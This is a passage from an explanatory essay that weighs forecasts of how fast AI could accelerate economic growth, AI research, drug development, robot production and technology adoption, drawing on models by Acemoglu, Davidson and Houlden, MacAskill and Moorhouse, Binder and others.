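A year in which output doubles need not be part of a longer period of rapid growth. In Erdil and Besiroglu's third argument, which rests on this point, rapid automation causes a surge in output that may be only temporary. If machines take over many tasks within a short time, output moves to a higher level. The growth rate is that rise divided by the length of the transition, so a transition that took thirty years would barely show in the annual figures, while the same transition in one year would look like explosive growth.

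In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, machines with unlimited capacity would double output by taking over half of all tasks if workers stayed in their jobs, or 29% if workers moved to the remaining tasks. Suppose this happened within a year and growth then returned to 3%. After ten years, output would be 2.6 times its starting level, compared with 1,024 times if it had doubled every year. Output would double in the first year in both cases, so that year's figures alone could not be used to distinguish them.

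A single jump in output requires weaker assumptions than lasting growth. It can happen without automating research, and bottlenecks matter less because output only has to double. But it requires enough machines at the start of the year. On Trammell and Korinek's optimistic assumption, today's chips might support ten million virtual researchers, while the American labour force is about 165 million. At one doubling every ten months, the chips would take more than three years to match that workforce, even if they were used for nothing else. Software can spread to existing computers within days, so a sudden jump is most plausible if a large stock of chips already exists when the software becomes capable enough. Even then, the software could do only work that people can do through a computer, and automating physical work in factories, fields and hospitals would require robots.

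### Why Acemoglu's estimate is so low

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached a very different result in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years. He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will profitably take over in that time, just under 5%, by the average cost saving on those tasks, about 15%. This gives a total productivity gain of about 0.7% over the decade.

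Changing his inputs one at a time shows where the gap comes from:

- If AI took over all tasks but still saved only 15% of their cost, productivity would grow by about 1.6% a year over the decade.
- If AI saved 90% of the cost but took over only 5% of tasks, the gain would be about 0.4 or 0.5 percentage points a year.
- If AI took over all tasks and saved 90% of their cost, productivity would rise tenfold, which is 26% a year for ten years.

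Growth therefore approaches 30% only if savings are large and coverage is nearly complete. To get from there to a one-year doubling, the models add reinvestment of output in more machines and research done by those machines, neither of which is in Acemoglu's multiplication. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, similarly attributes the range of estimates to assumptions about how many tasks AI covers, how much tasks depend on one another, how quickly firms adopt AI and reorganise, and whether innovation speeds up.

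Acemoglu estimates what AI similar to today's will do within ten years, while the explosive-growth models start from machines that can do everything, so an economist could accept both without contradiction. Charles Jones and Anton Korinek, who are among the economists most interested in explosive growth, are two of the five researchers who wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute. The mildest of its three scenarios adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. But Acemoglu's estimate depends heavily on the share of tasks he assumes AI will affect, and that share could become out of date quickly if AI systems improve faster than he assumed.

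Economic data so far are much closer to what Acemoglu describes. Trammell and Korinek report that growth is not rising, that capital and labour still complement each other, and that computers' share of capital is not growing rapidly. If automation spread gradually through production, those figures should begin to change years before output doubled within a year. They would give much less warning if AI first automated its own development and the rest of the economy changed afterwards, because growth could look normal until shortly before it rose sharply.

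## Whether years of AI progress could be compressed into one

AI research may be among the first kinds of work that AI systems can do without people. Most of it takes place on computers, its results are often easy to measure, and the companies that would automate it know the work better than anyone. If AI systems took it over, they would design better AI systems, which would do the next round of research. This loop could run without new hardware, because better software lets the same chips run more artificial researchers or more capable ones. A company can also put an improved system to work almost at once, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build. Accelerating AI progress from this loop alone is usually called a *software intelligence explosion*.

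In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate how much progress the loop could fit into a year. Their scenario starts when an AI company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. They assume that the company's computing power stays fixed from then on and that nobody pauses the work to check that the new systems are safe.

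Davidson and Houlden measure AI progress in years at the recent rate. They equate one year with a tenfold rise in effective compute, so three years would be a thousandfold rise. It took about three years to get from GPT-2, which could write a passable paragraph, to the first ChatGPT, and about three more to get to o3, a model that reasons through problems before it answers. They assume that better software and more hardware each contributed half of this progress. If hardware stayed fixed, software would therefore have to make two years' worth of its usual progress to produce one year of AI progress.

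### How the loop speeds up or fades

Let *S* be the quality of AI software, measured by how many equally useful AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. Research effort *R* combines labour *L* with the computing power *E* that researchers use for experiments:

*R* = *L*^*w* *E*^(1−*w*),

where *w* is the weight of labour. Software then improves according to the research equation from the previous section:

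growth rate of *S* ∝ *R*^*λ* / *S*^*φ*.

As before, *λ* allows for duplicated work and *φ* for ideas getting harder to find. Because the AI systems are now the researchers, *L* rises in proportion to *S*, while *E* stays the same. The growth rate of software is therefore proportional to *S*^(*λw*−*φ*), and progress accelerates only if *λw* is larger than *φ*. In other words, the returns to research effort,

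*r* = *λw* / *φ*,

have to be above 1. This *r* is the number of times software doubles when total past research labour doubles. If *r* is 2, a doubling of past labour makes the AI workforce four times as large, which is more than enough to bring about the next doubling sooner. If *r* is a half, the workforce grows by only 41% and each doubling takes longer than the last.

How quickly the pace changes also depends on *p* = *λw*, which measures how much faster research goes when the amount of labour suddenly doubles. Each doubling of software takes

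2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

times as long as the one before. Davidson and Houlden also set a ceiling on how good software can get. Each doubling lowers *r* by the same amount, so that *r* reaches zero at the ceiling and progress stops.

### One run of the model

Their median inputs are an eightfold initial speed-up in software progress, an *r* of 1.2, a *p* of 0.3 and a ceiling 11 years of AI progress away. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so the first doubling after full automation takes about 11 days. One year of AI progress equals eight software doublings, which puts the ceiling 88 doublings away. Working through the doublings one at a time gives these results:

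| AI progress so far, at the recent rate | Time since full automation | Length of the next software doubling | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11 days | 1.20 |
| 1 year | 2.7 months | 9 days | 1.09 |
| 2 years | 5.0 months | 9 days | 0.98 |
| 3 years | 7.3 months | 10 days | 0.87 |
| 4 years | 10.3 months | 14 days | 0.76 |
| 5 years | 15 months | 27 days | 0.65 |
| 6 years | 26 months | 79 days | 0.55 |

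The first twelve months produce roughly 4.4 years of AI progress, mostly because of the initial jump in research labour. That jump makes software progress eight times faster, but hardware no longer contributes, so AI progress as a whole is only four times faster. At that constant pace, the year would produce four years of progress. AI systems improving their successors add less than half a year, because *r* drops below 1 after about five months and progress begins to slow.

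The loop matters far more if *r* starts higher. With an initial *r* of 2.4 and the other inputs unchanged, the same procedure produces ten years of AI progress in about half a year. Progress then almost stops because software has nearly reached its ceiling.

Forethought's simulations vary all four inputs at random within wide ranges, including an initial speed-up of 2 to 32 times, an *r* of 0.4 to 3.6, and a ceiling of 6 to 16 years of progress. At least three years of AI progress fit into one year in about 60% of the simulations, and at least ten years in about 20%. Fitting thirty years into one would require either a further 10³⁰-fold gain in efficiency or a new kind of AI that does not depend on such gains. Davidson and Houlden think the new kind of AI is more likely.

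These percentages assume that full automation has already happened, so they don't include the chance that it comes much later than expected or never. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers. When they let AI speed up research gradually over five years instead of all at once, the chance of ten years of progress in one rose from 17% to 32%. They attribute the rise to this version's more favourable inputs, which shows how much the result depends on them.

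### Where the inputs come from

The estimate of the initial speed-up rests mainly on guesses. Five AI researchers estimated how much faster AI progress would go with 900 times the labour. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with an average of 5, equivalent to 10 times for software alone. When the same five estimated each source of speed separately, their answers implied 28 times for software. The equations above give about 15 times, because having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 2.8 and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 5.5. Adding researchers helps less because they duplicate work and share the same computers. Davidson and Houlden chose a more cautious estimate of 8 times, partly because weaker AI systems would have made the easiest improvements before full automation arrived.

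They reached their value of *r* in several steps:

| Step | *r* after this step |
|---|---|
| Past gains in the training efficiency of image-recognition software | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes each system more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve systems after training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer exploit ever-larger hardware | 1.7 |
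| Software moves closer to its ceiling by 2030 | 1.2 |

Only the first number is estimated directly from past progress, and it comes from image recognition. The later steps are based on some evidence but also a lot of judgement. They nearly triple the figure, then lower it to below its starting value. Without the second step, the final value would be under 1. This makes it hard to put much weight on the 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump.

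The ceiling is less certain still. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸ computing operations, compared with about 10²⁴ for a human lifetime of learning. AI learning would therefore have to become 10,000 times more efficient to match a person's. They then guess how far learning could improve beyond the human brain, since the brain is limited by the size of the skull and spends much of its time on things other than AI research. These guesses don't rule out a much more distant ceiling. If it were 44 years of progress away instead of 11, the median inputs would produce about 8 years of AI progress in the first twelve months instead of 4.4. With no ceiling, *r* would stay at 1.2 and the formula would reach infinite software quality after about 11 months.

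### A tenfold pace within eighteen months

A more recent calculation gives the feedback loop a much larger role. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of *r* for three fields of AI research, which have central values between 1.2 and 1.9. It concludes that if *r* stayed at such levels after full automation and nothing else held research back, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. The paper's 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. Davidson is also an author, so the two forecasts are not fully independent.

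The calculation starts at today's pace, with software efficiency doubling in 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

Software progress reaches a tenfold pace only at the end of that period, so the last twelve of the 17 months contain about three ordinary years of progress, not ten. The nine doublings would ordinarily take about 40 months. To fit ten ordinary years into the following twelve months, software would have to keep the tenfold pace through another 27 doublings, becoming about a hundred million times more efficient. If *r* never fell, the formula would give infinite software quality less than two months after the ninth doubling. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually drop below 1 but say that nobody knows how much progress would come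 first.

Their median *r* is close to Forethought's, yet their loop accelerates much faster, mainly because of *λ*, which averages 1.4 in the estimates they use. At that value, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2.6, which is hard to reconcile with their own warning that additional researchers duplicate one another's efforts. With the same *r* and Forethought's *p* of 0.3, a tenfold acceleration from today's pace would take about six years instead of a year and a half. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, but whether it accelerates quickly enough to transform a single year depends at least as much on how well a huge number of researchers can work in parallel.

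The estimates of *r* are also uncertain. In two of the three fields, the 90% interval extends below 1, down to 0.38 in one case. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people named on published papers, which misses people in neighbouring fields and includes some who contributed little. Their data also come from years when computing power grew rapidly, so some of the progress they attribute to software may have come from hardware. In that case, *r* would be lower once hardware stopped growing. But most estimates ignore improvements made after training, and including these would raise *r*.

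### Whether experiments would run short of computers

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and if the hardware stayed fixed, a workforce 900 times as large would have to share the same computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of models it released.

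Forethought's equation assumes that labour can always partly make up for a shortage of experiments, for instance by choosing them better. Its median case gives labour and computing power equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 1, so 900 times the labour produces 30 times the research effort, before allowing for duplicated work. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same increase in labour would only about double research effort, so an initial eightfold speed-up would be impossible however clever the researchers were.

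Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity from how AI companies divided their spending between staff and computers as prices changed. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. The answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, according to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion is impossible. More efficient software would not solve the problem by itself, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and training in the same proportion, so the next generation of experiments grows by a matching amount.

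There is some evidence that the gains from better algorithms depend on scale. In research that Cunningham and colleagues discuss, Hans Gundlach and others found that improved algorithms made training about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the scale of the largest models, but only 1.5 times at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues show how a lack of hardware could stall progress, using an extreme case in which AI capability equals the amount of training computation *T* multiplied by either *T* or the quality of the algorithms *A*, whichever is smaller. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more hardware.

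They also offer an innocent explanation. AI companies expected to have more hardware every year, so they may have looked for algorithms that would suit it. Researchers who knew their hardware would stay the same might look for other improvements and find them. AI systems could also learn to predict from small experiments what will work in large ones, as researchers already do to some extent. The evidence doesn't settle the matter, but the objection is serious because, if it is correct, there may be neither an initial jump nor an acceleration after it.

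### When AI can do most research tasks but not all

The models above treat research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers could replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

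He therefore divides AI progress into two parts. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI systems can do, and *efficiency* is how much work they do on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold research back, as in the models of partial automation in the previous section. If only capability improves, a fixed number of artificial researchers must cover more and more tasks.

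Each part has its own version of *r*, which must exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the yearly growth of AI output per unit of computing power by the yearly growth of research staff, and gets 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate. He uses METR's test tasks to estimate how research work divides between short and long tasks, which implies that each doubling of the length AI systems can handle automates about 60% of the remaining human work. After removing the progress that came from additional hardware, he gets 3.45.

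Both conditions hold at these central values, though the efficiency condition only barely does. When Tadepalli varies the inputs over the range of published evidence, both conditions hold in 49% of simulations, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. He cautions that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress matters most. In the fifth of simulations where efficiency progress is slowest, none produces an explosion, while 85% do in the fifth where it is fastest. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

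Tadepalli's result for capability is less secure than it looks. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite end, and a system that succeeds at half of them still needs somebody to find the failures. Chan and colleagues note that a system can do well on such tests without making real work more productive, and that GPT-6, an OpenAI model from September 2026, cannot solve some debugging problems that experienced researchers solve in hours or days. Tadepalli's model also leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments or training, so his 49% figure does not account for the objection discussed above.

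Uneven automation could also produce a short burst of progress. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. AI systems are good at improving such code because they can quickly check whether it runs faster. But if the code already uses half of the chip's capacity, even a perfect version could only double its speed. Further progress would then depend on work such as improving the model's basic design, where proper tests take longer and cost more.

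### How long each generation takes

A better AI researcher has to be trained before it can be used, and the largest training runs can take three months or more. At that speed, a year allows at most four generations. Fitting three years of AI progress into one would require each generation to have about 5.6 times the effective compute of the one before, and fitting in ten years would require 316 times as much. Three-month training runs are therefore compatible with the three-year forecast but make the ten-year forecast much harder to believe.

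Companies could shorten training runs by using some of their efficiency gains to train equally good systems faster, instead of training better ones in the same time. Forethought tested this by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. With that requirement, the estimated chance of fitting three years of progress into one was 57%, about the same as without it. In Davidson and Houlden's rough median case for accelerating progress, software efficiency doubles about five times before the pace of progress doubles, so using one more doubling to shorten training slows progress only a little. Companies can also improve an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either method can go.

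Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the kind of growth possible depends on the time needed to complete the loop, which he calls the *generation time*. If each generation takes a fixed time, capability cannot become infinite by a finite date, however large the improvement from one generation to the next. Hyperbolic growth therefore requires the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero, but the time a physical process takes will stop shrinking at some point.

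Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite on any date. One example obeys

d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*,

where *A* is the capability of the AI system. Starting from 10, it reaches 100 after a certain time, 10,000 after the same time again, and 100 million after a third equal interval. In models where the growth of *A* depends on a fixed power of *A*, anything faster than exponential runs to infinity, so these models leave this possibility out.

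Whether the curve would eventually become infinite makes little difference to what could happen in a single year. Several years of AI progress could fit into one on any of these curves if the first few generations are quick and bring large improvements. Ord's result is more relevant to claims of decades or centuries of AI progress in a year, because that much progress would take many generations, so each would have to be very short.

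### Data and narrow progress

AI systems learn from data, and Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are more capable than they are. Recent progress in mathematics and programming has relied more on systems learning from their own successful attempts. This works well in AI research, where a system can change code and measure the effect, but less well in biology, where results are slower and noisier.

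Researchers disagree about how much of the past improvement in algorithms was really an improvement in data. Cunningham and colleagues cite the view that most of it came from better data, including better-filtered text and the expensive examples that companies buy to refine their models. Companies can probably make the gain from filtering only once. But AI systems might be able to make new training exercises for themselves, in which case data would become another part of the loop.

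Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate first in a narrow set of abilities, such as programming, mathematics and improving algorithms, than in all abilities at once. The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research needs only the abilities that help with that research. It could run quickly while AI systems improved slowly at judging which problems are worth studying, or at learning an unfamiliar job. A year might then contain several years of AI progress on programming tests but only one or two in other abilities, a difference that an average over all tests would hide. Narrow progress could also spread to other abilities, for example if AI researchers found a way for systems to learn from far fewer examples.

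### How much AI speeds up AI research today

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own work AI does. Anthropic reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. According to Chan and colleagues, it also reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% to 26% in the months to August 2026. Anthropic calculated the second figure by dividing the work into 378 kinds of task and weighting each by the staff time it takes.

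Neither figure measures how much faster AI is improving. If AI took over a quarter of the work without using any staff time, and the staff moved to the rest, the company would do about a third more work, as long as the mix of tasks stayed the same. Writing code is only part of research, and more code does not necessarily mean more discoveries. How fast both shares rose is more striking than their level, since an increase from 1% to 26% in about half a year could make an estimate of what AI can do out of date before anyone publishes it.

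Technical workers in a METR survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Staff at Anthropic reported being about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's models from spring 2026, though Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate. An earlier experiment gives their doubt some support. It found that AI tools in early 2025 made experienced programmers slower.

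Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold figure to test whether the loop can already sustain itself. They measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. In their model, progress would accelerate without more hardware or staff if each additional point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave programmers little or no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is less than the loop needs to sustain itself. Productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold to reach 15% a point.

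This result is uncertain because the 15% threshold assumes that training efficiency triples each year. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of a tenfold yearly gain, which would lower the threshold to about 7% if everything else stayed the same. A productivity gain of 9% per point would then be enough, but the 4% gain implied by doubled productivity, the top of the range in METR's survey, would still fall short. The outcome here therefore also depends on the measurement that Tadepalli found most important. Cunningham and colleagues expect the productivity gain from each additional point to keep rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

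The record of AI progress is harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues describe the last few years as rapid but largely steady. On METR's tests, however, the length of task that AI systems complete in half of their attempts doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 and every 131 days from 2023. This speed-up isn't clear evidence of the feedback loop, because hardware also grew quickly over the same period. Tadepalli uses an estimate that slightly less than half of the growth in task length came from better software.

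Companies have much of the information needed to tell the two causes apart, but Cunningham and colleagues found almost no published data comparing what companies spend on running AI systems that do research with what they spend on staff and experiments. OpenAI has said that coding agents' share of its research computing grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, without giving the share itself. It could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%, which would have very different implications.

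## How fast new capabilities change the physical economy and daily life

If AI companies fitted several years of progress into one, the first result would be better AI systems in data centres. Before those systems changed daily life, companies would have to turn their capabilities into products, test them, get permission to sell them, build the capacity to produce them and persuade people to use them. Firms would then have to reorganise their work around them. More intelligence would speed up some of these steps enormously and others hardly at all. Medicine shows the difference well because companies and regulators record how long each step takes.

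### A drug designed in a day

Scientists designed a Covid-19 vaccine in about two days. Chinese researchers published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and by 13 January Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled the design of their vaccine. The first volunteer received it 63 days later. Early trials took another 133 days, the main trial produced its first results 112 days after that, and American regulators authorised the vaccine 32 days later. A machine that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two of the more than 340 days.

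Those eleven months were exceptionally fast. Governments paid for production before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, and companies overlapped trials that they normally run one after another. Even so, the regulator did not hold its key meeting on the rival Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine until almost a month after the trial results. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse say they think one cause may have been a rule that requires 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

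An ordinary drug takes far longer. These are rough times for a pill against a chronic disease:

| Step | Usual time | What AI could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing the molecule | Several years | Nearly all of it | Making the molecule and checking that it works |
| Safety tests in animals | 1–2 years | Planning and analysis | Giving the drug for up to nine months |
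| Human trials | 6–8 years | Choosing patients, dropping failures early | Waiting for the disease to run its course |
| Regulator's review | About 1 year | Writing and checking the application | Meetings, notice periods, inspections |
| Building a factory | 1–3 years, partly during the trials | Design | Construction and test runs |
| Adoption by doctors and patients | Years | Advice, finding suitable patients | Trust, insurance, appointments |

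On these figures, a pill that AI designed in a day would reach its first ordinary patients eight to eleven years later.

Whether a trial can go faster depends on what the researchers are waiting for. If they are waiting for heart attacks, having more participants or participants at higher risk shortens the wait. For example, if they need 600 heart attacks to judge a drug and 3% of participants have one each year, a trial with 10,000 people takes about two years and one with 40,000 takes about six months. Moderna's main Covid-19 vaccine trial was quick because it needed fewer than 200 cases, and the virus was spreading so fast that they occurred within four months.

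But a six-month trial can't show whether a drug does harm after five years, however many volunteers take part. AI might predict the long-term effect from early scans or blood tests. Regulators would probably want to see some of those predictions come true before relying on them, and the first time, that would take the same five years.

Long clinical trials delay new drugs, but they don't necessarily limit how fast medicine changes once those drugs arrive. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials succeeds. If AI raised that to five in ten, the same trials would yield five times as many new drugs a year, though each would take as long as before. Patients would notice little change for most of a decade, then a great deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same point about technology in general, arguing that fixed delays of a few years would postpone a period of rapid progress without cancelling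 it. This holds as long as the delays don't grow, but they would if AI produced a hundred times as many promising drugs, because companies would run short of volunteers and clinics.

### A century of technology in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse make the best-known case that technology as a whole could accelerate this much. They think a century of technological progress within a decade is more likely than not once AI systems can collectively match human researchers. They imagine everything from 1925 to 2025 happening by 1935, with about 200 days between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic bomb test. Because people would not speed up too, they also compare it to a century of ordinary length in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

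Their calculation uses the same kind of research equation as the growth models. A century of progress means a hundred years of productivity growth at 1.25% a year. Fitting that into ten years requires total research effort to rise at least 600-fold, roughly doubling every year. In their conservative scenario, companies can no longer scale up training and there is no software intelligence explosion, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. In the model, that growth yields more than 300 years of progress.

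MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise that much research depends on physical experiments, so they assume that making a century of progress in a decade needs a 10,000-fold increase in research effort, which is still far below a ten-million-fold increase. They expect AI researchers to learn more from each experiment by planning it very carefully, to reuse old data, and to replace some experiments with simulations. Investors would also have strong reasons to pay for more laboratories and, later, for robots to run them.

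The size of that allowance is a guess, and a footnote in the paper, which MacAskill and Moorhouse credit to the economist Philip Trammell, shows how much depends on it. In the footnote's scenario, AI systems quickly finish the work that many researchers can share, then have to wait for experiments that must be run one after another. Ten million times the research effort then makes technology improve only about 13 times as fast, even if ideas never get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that if ideas do get harder to find, the case for a tenfold speed-up is no longer clear.

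They also point out that average progress could reach a century in a decade with no progress in medicine, provided that mathematics, computer science and similar fields advanced enough. This helps their claim about technology but makes it less relevant to daily life. Even if every field kept pace, a century in a decade would mean ten ordinary years of progress per calendar year, about the change from 2016 to 2026. Only something like the unadjusted 300 years, or thirty years of progress per calendar year, would come near to making the world unrecognisable within a year.

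### Machines that build more machines

New designs change the physical world only as fast as they can be built. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an "industrial explosion" once robots can do nearly all skilled manual work, because factories could then produce more factories without needing more human workers.

Their simplest example starts from the one to three years it now takes to build power plants and high-tech factories. Suppose a group of automated factories can build an equal number of new ones in two years, and three-quarters of them do so while the rest make other goods. The number of factories then grows by 75% every two years, or about 32% a year, and doubles about every two and a half years. That rate is just above the threshold for explosive growth and well short of doubling in one year.

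An estimate based on profits gives faster growth. A humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and works around the clock could do the work of about five people on $50,000 a year. After $25,000 a year in running costs, it would pay for itself in less than six months, so its owner could double the number of robots twice a year. This holds only for the first robots, because the price of their work would fall as millions more arrived. If it dropped to a quarter of today's wages and nothing else changed, the robot would take more than two and a half years to pay for itself, though cheaper robots would shorten that.

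MacAskill and Moorhouse look to biology for an upper limit. Fruit flies have brains, digestion and limbs, and in ideal conditions can double their total mass in under a week. This shows that matter can copy itself quickly, but no engineer knows how to build machinery that does the same.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses industry data to estimate how fast the physical economy could grow with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, starts with US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. He replaces the workers with robots and computer chips, then calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they put their output back into expansion. In his model, physical output doubles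 about once a year, or in well under two years once he includes construction delays. The result barely changes even if robots and chips cost ten times as much, because they make up a small part of the total.

The calculation assumes no new technology. Growth is fast because the machine economy reinvests what it makes, whereas people now consume about four-fifths of output and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. If the machine economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. Without fossil fuels, doubling would take closer to two years than one.

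This speed applies to an economy that is already automated. Binder expects that an economy starting with today's factories would take several years to double its total production, because capable robots and the machine tools for making them are scarce. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. The fastest-growing economy would make mostly machinery, materials and energy, so households might at first notice higher prices as investors outbid them for equipment and construction workers. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, commented that his analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems fair, because his method calculates the most an economy could do.

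In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) study the start of such a build-out, before robots can do much to build other robots. They estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Building a new factory takes at least six to nine months in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. Among parts, precision reducers, the gear units that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, limit production most. The present supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if all of it went to them.

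If robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and demand surged, Denain and Rivière think that producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. If ten million robots each did the work of five people, they would add the equivalent of 50 million workers, about 1.4% of the world's labour force. Robots could therefore transform manufacturing over a decade, but during the first year after a breakthrough most of the new factories would still be under construction.

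### Why earlier technologies took decades

Even with enough machines, the speed of change depends on how quickly people put them to use. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention. A later study from the World Intellectual Property Organization, *How do new technologies diffuse*, covers 31 technologies, including newer digital ones, and puts the average at 41 years.

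These averages overstate the likely delay for AI in rich countries. They include poor countries that adopted late, and technologies that needed railways, wires or ships. Comin and Hobijn also found that newer technologies spread faster. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, reports that the gap between countries in their use of a technology closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. But even a delay a tenth as long would be more than four years.

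The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor generalise from this history in *AI as Normal Technology*, which divides the path from laboratory to society into four stages: a new method, a useful product, early adoption, and the changes to organisations, laws and habits that let people benefit fully. Each stage has its own speed limits, and most of these lie outside the AI system, so the system can't remove them by improving itself. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects, but over decades. When asked what the world would look like in 2027, they answered "pretty much like the world in 2025".

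Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts, and gained little. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Slow adoption can also slow invention. Narayanan explains in slides for the World Bank that self-driving cars took decades to develop partly because developers had to improve them through driving on real roads, and companies could put them there only as fast as safety allowed.

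Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ChatGPT's rapid growth does not contradict this picture, because access is different from use. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and OpenAI reported about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. Yet almost a year after OpenAI added slower but more capable "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. According to Narayanan, when 40% of American adults were using generative AI, it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

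Firms have moved even more slowly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, half would use it in about five years, though adoption often speeds up partway through. A firm counts as a user whether it has rebuilt its business around AI or bought a single subscription.

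Software developers have adopted new tools much faster. Coding agents, which write and change programs with little supervision, became common in the first half of 2025. *Agentic Much* (2026) estimates that by February 2026, 22% to 29% of some 128,000 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had adopted them. Programmers already worked on computers, could check the results in minutes and didn't need anyone's permission to try a new tool.

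Even there, most of the gain disappeared on the way to users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers and compared each new user of AI tools with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Their estimates cover the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone:

| What they measured | Output with AI tools, compared with none |
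|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The losses fit the theory of bottleneck tasks, because people still had to review the code, combine it and decide what to release. The data imply an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. At that elasticity, if code and human work mattered equally, unlimited code would raise overall output by just 26%.

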